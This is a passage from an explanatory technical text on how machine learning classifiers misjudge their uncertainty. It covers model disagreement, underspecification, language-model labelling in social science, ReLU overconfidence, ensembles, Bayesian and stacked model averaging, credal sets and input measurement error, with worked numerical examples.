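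Developers can also try to remove the disagreement. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) does this partly by correcting outliers, which are training examples whose labels none of the good models can predict. Outliers can make predictions vary widely among similar cases. The paper also uses validation data, a further set of labelled cases, to find and correct local biases. Its methods reduced disagreement across several datasets while accuracy remained competitive. But if the validation data contain few cases of some kind, the corrected models may agree on a wrong answer for them.

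### When conditions change

Models can disagree much more on data that differ from the training data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. These models may rely on different features of the input. They score alike while those features occur together, but when the features no longer occur together, some models fail and others do not. D'Amour and colleagues argue that this explains many failures of models in use.

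D'Amour and colleagues tested ten networks trained to detect signs of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, the last stage of training. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The ten AUCs varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set of 3,712 images.

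The researchers' statistical test gave fairly strong evidence of a real difference for one camera type (z = 2.47, p = 0.007), although some extra variation would be expected in scores from only 287 images. A hospital with that camera could therefore end up with a better or worse network by chance, and its score on the standard test would give little warning.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar problems with skin images and health records. They also compared networks of a common design, ResNet-50, on everyday photographs. Pairs of these networks disagreed on 16.0% of images from the standard ImageNet collection, but on 50.9% of those from ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings. Some of that increase occurs because ObjectNet is harder, and networks that make more mistakes can disagree more often.

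*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) applies the idea to studies that claim a better method for medical images. It adds the variation between random seeds to the usual statistical comparison and shows by simulation that such claims then need stronger evidence. The study is preliminary. For example, suppose the difference between two methods' scores has a standard error of 1 percentage point because the number of test images is limited. A lead of about 2 points would then be significant at the 5% level. If each method's score also varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the total standard error is √3, or about 1.73 points, and the lead must be about 3.4 points to be significant.

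### Language models as classifiers

Many researchers now label texts with a large language model instead of training their own classifier. They have to choose a model and write a prompt, and two reasonable choices can produce equally accurate labels that lead to opposite conclusions.

Suppose a political scientist has 500 speeches from each of two parties, and 100 speeches in each group are about the economy. Two language models each mislabel 50 of the 1,000 speeches, so both are 95% accurate. The first model wrongly labels 50 speeches by one party as economic. That party then appears to discuss the economy in 30% of its speeches, against 20% for the other, a highly significant difference. The second model's mistakes fall evenly on both parties and cancel out, so the political scientist correctly finds no difference.

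*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often labels from language models lead to wrong conclusions. The study repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 language models, and used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The conclusions were wrong for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models and about half with the smaller ones. In most of these errors, the analysis missed a real effect. More accurate labels helped, but on some tasks the risk of a wrong conclusion was still above 50% with an F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, of more than 0.93.

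Prompt wording accounted for under 1% of the explained variation in risk, compared with 21% for task characteristics. But someone who deliberately picked among the models and prompts could get a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect. These figures are about conclusions drawn from many labels, so they don't show what share of individual texts would be labeled differently.

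Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, question how much of this sensitivity to prompts is inherent in the models. They compared ten minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and listed the possible labels. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20–30% across the minimal prompts but only 2–3% across the more detailed ones.

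Part of the explanation is that researchers often extract a label by choosing the label word with the highest probability of coming next, however low that probability is. If "positive" gets 0.0003 and "negative" 0.0002, the answer is "positive". Rescaling these to add up to one gives 0.6 and 0.4, which hides that the model gave 99.95% of its probability to other words.

Clear instructions did not always help, and on a dataset of news topics they lowered the average accuracy. Adding two worked examples per class to the prompt was the most reliable remedy. Pecher and colleagues tested models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They measured how much accuracy varied rather than how often labels changed. Two prompts that both reach 90% accuracy on a two-class task could disagree on up to 20% of the texts, by the same reasoning as for the hospital's models.

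### Confidence far from the training data

In all these cases, comparing several models would at least reveal the disagreement. But a whole model family can also share a tendency to be confident where it has no data. Most simple neural networks use the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units becomes more and more confident as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction. The argument has five steps:

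1. For any particular input, each unit is either on, and passes its value along unchanged, or off, and outputs zero.
2. As long as the same units stay on, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds. Its logits are then Vx + a, where x is the input, V a fixed matrix and a a fixed vector.
3. A network has a finite number of units, so there are finitely many on-off patterns. They divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, each with its own V and a.
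4. A point that keeps moving in a straight line never returns to a region it has left, because the regions are convex. Eventually it enters one that extends without limit and stays there.
5. From then on, each logit rises or falls in a straight line with distance. The logit with the steepest upward slope moves ahead of the others without limit, so the softmax gives its class a probability that approaches 1.

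For example, suppose a two-class network has one input, x, and the difference between its logits is 0.8x − 1 when x is above 5. At x = 5 the difference is 3, and the network gives the favoured class a probability of 0.953. At x = 10 the difference is 7 and the probability is 0.9991, and at x = 20 the difference is 15 and the probability is 0.9999997. If all the training data lie below x = 5, no example supports odds of about three million to one at x = 20. The data influence which class the network favours there, but the probability is so extreme because the logit difference keeps growing linearly with x.

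Step 5 has an exception when two classes share the steepest slope, for instance because the point moves parallel to the boundary between them. Their probabilities then settle at intermediate values. Hein and colleagues proved the result in 2019 for inputs whose features all grow in proportion. Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved in *Know Your Limits* that when a single feature grows, under mild conditions, the network's uncertainty converges to a fixed level instead of continuing to rise with distance. The same holds for several methods that combine the predictions of many networks.

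In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) tested six methods on artificial data with two inputs and two classes. Four were based on neural networks, including an ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout. The other two, a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture, were nonparametric Bayesian models, whose complexity can grow with the data. The researchers trained each method on between 250 and 10,000 examples, nearly all within about 30 units of the centre, then collected predictions for points 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000 units from the centre.

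All six methods were reasonably well calibrated on ordinary test data, so a calibration score would not have distinguished them. Far from the data, most of the network-based methods gave one class a probability of about 1, with an estimated uncertainty of about zero. The Gaussian process gave about 0.5, with high uncertainty. The Dirichlet process mixture also gave about 0.5 with the smallest training set, but its probabilities moved towards 1 as the training set grew, a shift the researchers suspect is a numerical error.

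Changing the networks' size and training settings rarely made their predictions less extreme far from the training data, and the settings that did also made the networks perform worse on ordinary data. Replacing ReLU with tanh, whose output has upper and lower limits, sometimes raised the uncertainty.

The Gaussian process stays near 0.5 because it assumes a starting value of 0.5 and adjusts it according to how similar the new input is to the training examples. Far from those examples, the similarity vanishes and the prediction returns to 0.5. This is a sensible default when there is no evidence, but it is not necessarily closer to the truth. In the outer part of the ordinary test data, the nonparametric models' probabilities were too close to 0.5 for both main datasets, while the networks' probabilities matched the true frequencies almost perfectly for one of them.

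The Gaussian process also failed a test in which both classes had identical distributions. With more data, its estimated uncertainty fell to nearly zero everywhere, even far from the training examples. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising from so few artificial datasets.

### Unfamiliar images

Experiments with images are more favourable to softmax confidence. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) trained each network on one of five image collections and tested whether its softmax outputs were less certain for images from the other four. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. Guessing would give 50%. The networks averaged 88.4%, ranging from 80.6% to 96.3% depending on the training collection. Networks first trained on a large general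 image collection averaged 99.5% in a similar test.

Pearce and colleagues explain this by what deep networks learn to detect. The later layers respond to features that distinguish the training classes, such as the strokes of a digit. A picture of a shirt has few of these features or has them in unusual combinations, so the responses are weaker, the logits lie closer together and the confidence is lower. To test this explanation, they ran 100 million random patterns through a network trained on tiny black-and-white digits. The patterns it classified most confidently contained shapes resembling digits.

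The arrangement of the boundaries between classes can also greatly affect how well a network detects unfamiliar inputs, while barely changing its accuracy. Pearce and colleagues fixed the weights of the last layer in different arrangements and trained the rest of each network on three kinds of digit. With evenly spread weights, accuracy was 99.6% and the AUC for detecting pictures of clothing was 98.9%. With another arrangement, accuracy was 99.3% but the AUC was only 69.5%. Ordinary training produced an arrangement close to the even one.

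Pearce and colleagues argue that examples with two inputs are misleading because they give a network almost no features to extract. The easiest way to create an unfamiliar input in two dimensions is to multiply a familiar one by a large number, as the ReLU argument does. This doesn't carry over to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness and a brighter digit is still the same digit. The average AUC fell 11.6 points short of 100%. They attribute at most 4.2 of those points to extrapolation and the other 7.4 to feature overlap, where a familiar and an unfamiliar image produce the same values in the network's last layer. No uncertainty measure that uses only those values can tell such images apart.

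These results are consistent with the ReLU proof, but they do not show that the probabilities are right, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A network that gave every familiar image a confidence of 0.999 and every unfamiliar one 0.99 would have a perfect AUC while being badly overconfident about the unfamiliar ones. Telling digits from clothing is also easier than noticing that a retinal photograph comes from a new camera. Pearce and colleagues caution that softmax confidence may work less well on other kinds of unfamiliar data.

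The ReLU argument is more relevant to tables of measurements, where a single value can be far outside the usual range. Ulmer and Cinà cite earlier work on hospital data in which several uncertainty methods failed to detect medically unfamiliar groups of patients. A change of units can also produce an extreme value. The number for creatinine, a blood marker, is about 88 times higher in micromoles per litre than in milligrams per decilitre, so a network trained on milligrams per decilitre could give a near-certain prediction for an ordinary result entered in micromoles per litre.

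## Ensembles, Bayesian networks and averaging over model families

When several equally good networks disagree about a new case, their disagreement is a sign of uncertainty that no single network's output contains. The methods that use this disagreement produce their predictions in different ways, and each can reveal uncertainty only about the parts of the model it varies.

### Four ways to get many predictions

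A Bayesian neural network has a distribution of plausible values for its weights, called the posterior, instead of a single fitted value for each. To make a prediction, a program draws a complete set of weights from the posterior, runs the input through the resulting network, and repeats this ten times or more. Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network, so developers approximate it. Variational inference, a common approximation, gives each weight its own bell curve and adjusts the curve's centre and width during training.

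Monte Carlo dropout, which Bilson and colleagues used for heart rhythms, needs only one trained network. Dropout normally removes random units only during training, but this method also removes them when the network is in use. With a dropout rate of 0.2 and layers of 100 units, each pass leaves out a different set of about 20 units per layer.

The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network and treats the posterior as a bell curve centred on that network's weights. The curve is wide in directions where changing the weights barely raises the loss, because the data do little to fix the weights in those directions. Mucsányi and colleagues describe the result as a bell curve over the logits, and the class probabilities are the average of the softmax over that curve.

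A logit difference of 3 in a two-class network gives a probability of 0.953. If the approximation gives that difference a standard deviation of 2, the average probability is about 0.87. The average is lower because raising the difference to 5 increases the probability only to 0.993, while lowering it to 1 reduces the probability to 0.731.

This averaging takes little computation. Mucsányi and colleagues found that drawing 1,000 sets of logits added about 7% to the running time of a ResNet-50. They also replaced the softmax with functions for which the average has a direct formula. In one version, this lowered the expected calibration error on ImageNet from 1.5% with sampling to 1.0%.

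A deep ensemble is simpler but needs more computing resources, because developers train several complete networks from different random starts. Valdenegro-Toro gives five as a typical number. Five networks take five times as much training as one, and *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that storage also grows in proportion to the number of networks. The thesis still describes ensembles as the best-performing method in practice for large models.

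One possible reason is that a network's loss has many separate low regions. Fisher and Marzouk note that the Laplace approximation covers one of these regions and that variational inference usually covers a few at most. An approximation built around one region understates the uncertainty when other regions give different predictions, as some did in their small networks. An ensemble can reach several regions because its members start training from different random starting points.

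### Measuring disagreement

For classifiers, researchers usually measure the spread with entropy, which is −Σ p log₂ p in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. The decomposition is

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement

Suppose one ensemble member gives two classes probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives 10% and 90%. Averaging their predictions gives 50% for each class, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each member's entropy is 0.47 bits, so the average entropy is also 0.47 bits, and the remaining 0.53 bits are due to disagreement between the members. Researchers treat the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement, also called mutual information, as epistemic uncertainty.

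| Members' probabilities for class 1 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.99, although class 2 is correct | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

In the last row, both members make the same mistake, so the ensemble shows almost no uncertainty of either kind. The same thing happens with the additive model of the two drugs. A logistic regression's log loss has a single minimum, so ten regressions trained on the same patients from different random starts all give a 99.86% chance of recovery with both drugs. The ensemble's total uncertainty is 0.015 bits and its disagreement is zero.

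*Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) explains that the same decomposition works for dropout passes, posterior samples and ensemble members. But it argues that a single number for disagreement doesn't show which classes are in doubt. For example, an eye-screening network whose predictions vary between two mild grades of disease can get the same score as one whose predictions vary between a mild and a severe grade.

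They therefore approximate the disagreement by dividing the variance of each class's probability by twice its average and summing over the classes. In the 90/10 example, if many passes split evenly between the two answers, both classes have a variance of 0.16 and an average of 0.5. Each term is 0.16, so the sum is 0.32 in natural-log units, or 0.46 bits, compared with the exact value of 0.53 bits. Dividing by the average matters for rare classes, because a class with an average probability of 0.01 cannot have a variance above 0.0099, however much the passes disagree.

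Toure and Stephens tested this on nearly 40,000 photographs of the retina, with four grades of disease, two of which require treatment. A system would refer the most uncertain images to a doctor and classify the rest itself. They measured how many serious cases the system labelled as mild among the images it classified, averaged over different referral rates. Ranking the images by disagreement about the serious grades reduced that number by 34.7% compared with ranking by total disagreement. Across their experiments, how they approximated the posterior mattered at least as much as which uncertainty measure they chose.

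### Variation from the data and from the training

Two networks of one design can differ because they learned from different data, or because training involves chance, such as the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Suppose researchers could collect two datasets and train two networks on each, which then give these probabilities for one patient:

| | First random start | Second random start | Average |
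|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Dataset 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The predictions within each dataset have a variance of 0.01, which is the procedural part. The averages for the two datasets have a variance of 0.0025, which is the data part. These add up to 0.0125, the variance of all four predictions. Someone who has only dataset 1 can measure only the procedural part, however many networks they train.

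Jiménez and colleagues tested this on the one-input curve where their ensemble's noise estimate had included its own bias. They generated 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each, from ten random starts. They then compared the variance over all 200 networks with the variance of a deep ensemble of ten networks trained on one dataset. With 100 training examples, the ensemble's variance averaged 0.007, compared with 0.041 for all 200 networks. With 500 examples, the figures were 0.004 and 0.013.

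An ensemble's spread cannot include the data part, because all its members learn from the same dataset. When Jiménez and colleagues removed that part from the reference, the two estimates were much closer. But the data part alone can't explain a gap as large as the one between 0.007 and 0.041, because the procedural part was larger at almost every point in their breakdown. An ensemble that captured all of the procedural part should therefore have reached at least half of the reference. Differences in training length may explain some of the rest. The reference networks always made 500 passes through the data, while the paper lists 50, 250 and 500 passes for the ensemble.

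A bootstrap ensemble trains each member on a random resample of the available dataset. This is meant to imitate drawing new datasets, but resampling cannot add cases that the original lacks. In the same test, with resamples of 60% of the data, the bootstrap ensemble's variance was 0.006 for 100 examples, no better than the ordinary ensemble's.

Jiménez and colleagues also trained networks to predict trip length from records of 1.2 million New York taxi trips. They divided the records into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each. The reference variance was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was procedural. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the records gave a variance of 0.0083, which is 86% of the procedural part and 64% of the total.

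A more favourable account of ensembles comes from Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, who studied classifiers and measured disagreement in entropy. They trained an ensemble on the full dataset, then made many reweighted versions of that dataset and trained an ensemble on each. With 25 versions and 25 networks per version, this took more than 600 networks for one task. They compared the two parts by fitting a line through the results for all test cases:

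| Task | Data part relative to procedural part | Ensemble's estimate relative to procedural part | Ensemble's rough share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 0.11 | 0.98 | 88% |
| ImageNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | 0.30 | 0.92 | 71% |
| AG News, topics of news articles | 0.37 | 0.88 | 64% |
| ISIC, skin lesions | 0.66 | 0.84 | 51% |

The last column follows from the other two. For CIFAR-10, it is 0.98 divided by 1.11.

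Both papers find that ensembles capture the procedural part, which is usually larger, but miss the data part. The taxi result of 64% is well within the range that Jain and Bates found. Jain and Bates see these findings as an explanation of why ensembles work, while Jiménez and colleagues see an incomplete estimate that users could mistake for a complete one.

The more cautious reading is safer for medical classifiers. The ensemble missed the most on the skin lesions, where it had only 900 training images. Jain and Bates also prove their estimator correct only for a model family that contains the truth, which they admit is doubtful for deep networks. Their "total" therefore includes all the variation between networks but excludes any mistake that all the networks share.

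Jain and Bates suggest that developers who want less uncertainty may do better to enlarge the ensemble than to collect more data. If 0.01 and 0.0025 are the true variances for the patient in the small table, a single network's prediction has a variance of 0.0125, while the average of ten networks has a variance of 0.01/10 + 0.0025, or 0.0035. Additional networks can remove at most 0.001 of that, so any large further reduction would have to come from more data. If all the networks err in the same direction, a larger ensemble makes the prediction less variable but does not correct the error.

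### Averaging over families

Developers have to fit more than one model family to include uncertainty about which family is right. For the patient who takes both drugs, the additive family predicts a 99.86% chance of recovery. The separate-rates family, which has a separate rate for each group, predicts 50%. An equal-weight average of the two predictions is 74.9%.

The average is still far above the true rate of 10%, but it is much less confident than the additive family alone. The disagreement between the two families is 0.30 bits, compared with none in an ensemble of additive models.

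The data do not justify equal weights or any others. If both analysts start with uniform priors over the three observed recovery rates, the two families give the recorded outcomes the same probability, however large the trial is. If their priors differ, one family may gain an advantage, but that advantage approaches a fixed factor as the trial grows. A factor of ten in favour of the additive family gives an average of 95%, and a factor of ten against it gives 55%.

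Bayesian model averaging is the standard way to set such weights. It has four steps:

1. Choose a list of families and give each a prior probability.
2. For each family, calculate the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded data averaged over the family's prior for its parameters.
3. Multiply this by the family's prior probability, and rescale the results so that they sum to one.
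4. Average the families' predictions with these weights.

The second step depends heavily on priors that hardly affect the predictions. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a parameter that probably lies between −1 and 1. A bell-curve prior with a standard deviation of 10 is almost flat over that range. Widening it to 100 leaves the family's predictions nearly unchanged but divides its weight by about ten.

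A few relevant cases can decide between the two families. Suppose ten patients take both drugs and only one recovers. After a large trial of the other three groups, the additive family gives each failure a probability of 1/730. The separate-rates family, with its uniform prior, gives the whole result a probability of 1/110, and the data now favour it by more than 10²³ to one. It gives the next such patient a 2/12, or 17%, chance of recovery, close to the true 10%.

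### When every family on the list is wrong

Bayesian model averaging worked for those ten patients because one family on the list contained the true model. If none does, the weights still move towards a single family as cases accumulate, because a small average advantage per case compounds. The same happens between the members of one family.

For example, suppose two fixed classifiers label satellite images, half of them taken in summer and half in winter. Classifier A is good in summer and B in winter:

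| | Probability of the correct class, summer | Probability of the correct class, winter | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.857 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.916 |
| Mixture of 52% A and 48% B | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.645 |

A's average loss is 0.059 lower than B's. After 100 images the weights favour A by about 360 to one, and after 1,000 by more than 10²⁵ to one. The Bayesian average is then the same as A alone, although a mixture would have a much lower loss. The weights measure how probable it is that each classifier alone generated all the data, and the candidates do not include using A in summer and B in winter.

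*Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) makes the same point more generally. When none of the candidate models is true, averaging almost always eventually settles on the single model closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The prediction then no longer reflects uncertainty about the model family.

Stacking chooses the weights by how well the combination predicts:

1. Fit each model with one case left out, record the probability it gives to that case's actual outcome, and repeat this for every case.
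2. Find the weights, none negative and all summing to one, that give the weighted average of those probabilities the lowest log loss.
3. Fit each model to all the data and combine their predictions with these weights.

For the satellite images, stacking would give A about 52% and B 48%. More data make these weights more precise but do not reduce either to zero.

Yao and colleagues compared Bayesian averaging and stacking on data drawn from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The eight candidates had the same standard deviation, and their means were the whole numbers from 1 to 8, so all of them were wrong. Bayesian averaging moved towards the candidate with mean 3, whose divergence from the true distribution is 0.08. Stacking combined several candidates and predicted better except in very small samples. Mixing 60% of the candidate with mean 3 and 40% of the one with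 mean 4, for example, reduces the divergence to about 0.011.

The researchers then added copies of the candidate with mean 4. With 15 observations averaging 3.4, the candidate with mean 3 has about 4.5 times as much weight as a single copy, so five copies together outweigh it. Bayesian averaging got worse as the number of copies grew, while stacking stayed the same apart from numerical noise. The effect of duplicates matters in machine learning because a list of candidates often contains many near-duplicates.

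Stacking that leaves out each case in turn requires refitting every model once per case. Yao and colleagues avoid the refitting with an approximation that reweights the fit to the full data, but they found it poor when there were fewer than about five cases per parameter. Deep networks usually have far more parameters than cases, so their developers would normally use a separate validation set instead.

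Stacking also uses the same weights for every input. A system that used A for every summer image and B for every winter image would have a loss of 0.164, far below the stacked mixture's 0.645. Stacking can't help with the two drugs either when no patient in the trial took both. The two families predict the recorded patients almost equally well, so almost any weights give the same score.

### Ensembles of different designs

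Developers of neural networks rarely calculate marginal likelihoods. A simpler way to average over model families is to train networks with different architectures or hyperparameters (settings fixed before training) and average the predictions of those that perform well. Varying the strength of regularisation is particularly useful in principle, because strongly and weakly regularised networks have different biases. Their disagreement can therefore reveal some of the bias that an ordinary ensemble hides.

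The measured gains from mixing model designs are modest. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) compared two ensembles that predicted vehicle paths, one whose networks shared a design and one whose networks differed slightly in design. Mixing the designs reduced the average position error from 0.65 to 0.58 (11%) and the error at the end of the path from 1.85 to 1.72 (7%). The members of the mixed ensemble also differed in capacity, so the variety of designs may not explain the whole improvement. Both ensembles remained overconfident, and their 95% intervals contained the true position much less than 95% of the time.

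Reusing existing models can make such an ensemble practical. *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (2025) does this for models that predict the forces between atoms. Research groups had already spent millions of hours of processor time training more than twenty architectures. The researchers ranked the available models by their error on a public test set, started with the five most accurate and added others one at a time. They settled on eleven and used their weighted disagreement to measure uncertainty. This requires no new training, but each uncertainty estimate requires running all eleven models.

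Few fields have so many public models for one task. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) points out that retraining a large model even once is rarely feasible. Methods that need less computation train only part of the network several times. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, describes ensembles whose members share their early layers and others that switch between fixed, overlapping subsets of one network's units. But sharing reduces the variety among members that ensembles depend on. The review also reports a warning that in large models even nominally independent members can behave like far fewer models, so their disagreement collapses.

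### Credal sets

All these averages need weights, and the two-drug trial provides no basis for them. A credal set avoids the problem by keeping a whole set of probability distributions. The simplest construction takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class:

| | Forest | Cropland | Grassland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Member 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
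| Member 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Credal interval | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

The credal set contains every probability distribution whose values lie within the three intervals. The average favours forest, but the credal set also includes distributions in which cropland is the most probable class, so a cautious system could report both classes.

For the patient who takes both drugs, the two families' predictions give an interval from 50% to 99.86%, which doesn't include the true 10%. If we use the separate-rates family's whole 95% interval, the credal interval runs from 2.5% to 99.86%, which includes the true value but tells the doctor almost nothing. Since there are no data on the combination, this wide interval reflects what is known more accurately than 75% does.

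Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether credal sets work better than ordinary averaging. Earlier comparisons had used different networks for the two approaches, but Wang and colleagues built both an average and a credal set from the same predictions. They did this for six types of model, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, and applied three measures of uncertainty to both forms.

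Neither form was better on every task. The differences were clearest when networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs were used to detect pictures of house numbers as unfamiliar. The usual entropy-based measure of disagreement had an AUC of 0.766, and the best credal measure, the generalised Hartley measure, had 0.830. But most of this gain came from the choice of measure, since the ordinary ensemble reached 0.817 when its spread was measured by the distance between its members' predictions. For setting aside cases that a network was likely to get wrong, the best scores for the two forms were almost identical.

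One popular credal measure, the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set, did badly. With two classes, the probability intervals from 0.5 to 1 and from 0 to 1 both score 1 bit, although the second is twice as wide. The Hartley measure distinguishes them, but it requires a calculation for every subset of the classes, of which there are 1,024 for ten classes and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred.

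A credal set built this way contains no more information than its members, so if every member outputs 0.99, the interval has zero width. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for capturing only the disagreement that comes from different random starts.

Credal deep ensembles try to overcome this by training each member to output a lower and an upper probability for every class. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) explains that the training loss favors intervals whose width reflects a possible shift in the data. Each member's interval can then show uncertainty even if the members agree. According to the 2026 review, these ensembles detect unfamiliar inputs better than standard ones and perform about as well on familiar data. The width still depends on the kinds of shift that the training loss allows for.

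Another method keeps every model whose likelihood is at least a fixed fraction of the best model's. Research on predictive multiplicity uses a similar rule to define competing models, and both drug families would qualify. But the set can contain only models that a person or a search procedure has tried.

### Predicting the classifier's errors

A different approach drops the comparison between models and learns from the classifier's mistakes. Jiménez and colleagues describe a method called direct epistemic uncertainty prediction:

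1. Train the classifier as usual.
2. Record its loss on labelled cases that it did not see in training.
3. Train a second model to predict that loss from the input.
4. Subtract an estimate of the loss that even a perfect classifier would have, because the outcome is partly random. The remainder is the epistemic uncertainty.

Because the second model learns from actual errors, it can detect a bias that all the members of an ensemble share. In the trial where 1% of patients took both drugs, the best additive model gave those patients a 99.7% chance of recovery, but only 10% recovered. Its average loss is about 5.2 for them and 0.33 for everyone else, while a perfect classifier would have a loss of 0.33 for every group. A second model that can tell the groups apart would therefore estimate an epistemic uncertainty of about 4.9 for patients who took both drugs and almost none for the others.

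Developers have to train and maintain the second model, and they need labelled cases beyond those used for the first. Jiménez and colleagues did not test the method, so they give no figures for how much it helps.

The second model also depends on its own model family and training data. In the original trial, nobody took both drugs, and the additive model's loss was about 0.33 in all three observed groups. A second model trained on those losses would most likely predict 0.33 for the combination too, so its estimate of epistemic uncertainty would be zero for the one group where the additive model is wrong.

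## How measurement error in the inputs is lost

Ensembles, Bayesian networks and averages over model families give every model the same input. If a road sensor reports −1°C when the surface is at 1°C, every member of an ensemble receives −1, and they may all classify the road as icy. An ordinary input contains only the readings, so a network calculates its probabilities without any information about how far each reading may be from the true value.

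### Kinds of measurement error

Random noise makes repeated readings scatter around the true value. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a weighing scale that shows slightly more or less each time. Averaging reduces this kind of error. If one reading has a standard deviation of 1 kg, the average of four has a standard deviation of 0.5 kg.

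A systematic error pushes the readings in one direction, so repeating the measurement doesn't remove it. For instance, a clinic may switch to another manufacturer's blood glucose monitor that is calibrated differently, which shifts every reading by a constant. The error can also depend on the true value. People tend to under-report their weight, and heavier people under-report it by more.

Part of the signal may also be missing or degraded. Duarte and colleagues describe a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in well-lit studio photographs and then used indoors, in poor light and with a scratched lens. Gruber and colleagues mention images that have lost some of their pixels. A program has to fill these gaps with a number, such as zero or an estimate from the other inputs, and the network processes that number as if it had been measured.

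Some inputs are the outputs of another model, such as a vehicle's speed estimated from video. *When Predictions Become Regressors* splits the error in such inputs into measurement noise and error from the model that produced them. The model's error does not average out over repeated runs on the same video, because it is the same each time.

### From 98% to 87%

Suppose a classifier estimates the chance of ice from the road's surface temperature T, in degrees Celsius, and that its rule is correct for true temperatures:

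logit of ice = 1 − 3T

At a reading of −1, the logit is 4 and the probability of ice is 98.2%. Now suppose the true temperature varies around the reading with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The logit then has a standard deviation s of 3, because each degree changes it by 3.

The probability that allows for this error is the classifier's probability averaged over the plausible true temperatures. This average has no exact formula, but dividing the logit by √(1 + πs²/8) before converting it to a probability gives a good approximation. Here the divisor is √(1 + 9π/8), or 2.13, so the logit falls from 4 to 1.88 and the probability from 98.2% to about 87%. Numerical integration gives 87.4%, so the chance of a clear road is about 13% rather than 2%.

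As with the Laplace approximation, the average falls because an error that lowers the logit changes the probability more than an equal error that raises it.

Averaging moves the probability towards 50% but never past it, and so leaves the predicted class the same, if there are two classes, the logit changes linearly with the input, and errors are equally likely in either direction. The predicted class can change if the network's output is high only in a narrow range of inputs. Suppose a machine vibrates dangerously at speeds between 995 and 1,005 revolutions per minute, and a network gives a 90% probability of danger inside that band and 5% outside it. If the speedometer reads 1,000 and its error has a standard deviation of 10, the true speed has only a 38% chance of being inside the band. The average probability of danger is then 0.38 × 0.9 + 0.62 × 0.05, or about 38%, so the predicted class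 changes from "dangerous" to "safe".

Errors in yes-or-no inputs can also change the predicted class. Kheirandish, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Classification with Noise in Discrete Inputs*, used a neural network to predict whether tuberculosis patients in Moldova would be cured. One input was the smear test, which is cheap and fast but often misses the bacteria. A culture is more reliable but takes about eight weeks. The researchers compared the network's predictions for five patients with and without the latest culture result. The culture result made no difference for two patients, one of whom the network classified correctly and the other incorrectly. For the other three, it mattered only at some follow-up visits.

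### Readings around the truth and truths around a reading

The figure of 87% assumes that the plausible true temperatures are spread evenly on both sides of the reading. For most instruments this is not quite right. Statisticians distinguish two kinds of random error:

- In classical error, the readings scatter around the true value, as with a thermometer or a weighing scale.
- In Berkson error, the true values scatter around the recorded one. *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* gives the example of islands contaminated after a nuclear accident, where researchers measure the exposure at many points on each island. If they assign the island's average to every inhabitant, each person's true exposure varies around that average.

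*Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies* points out that classical error makes the recorded values vary more than the true ones, while Berkson error makes them vary less. Real measurements can contain both kinds of error. *Quantifying the short-term effects of air pollution on health* estimated that the error in its fine-particle measurements was 43% classical and 57% Berkson.

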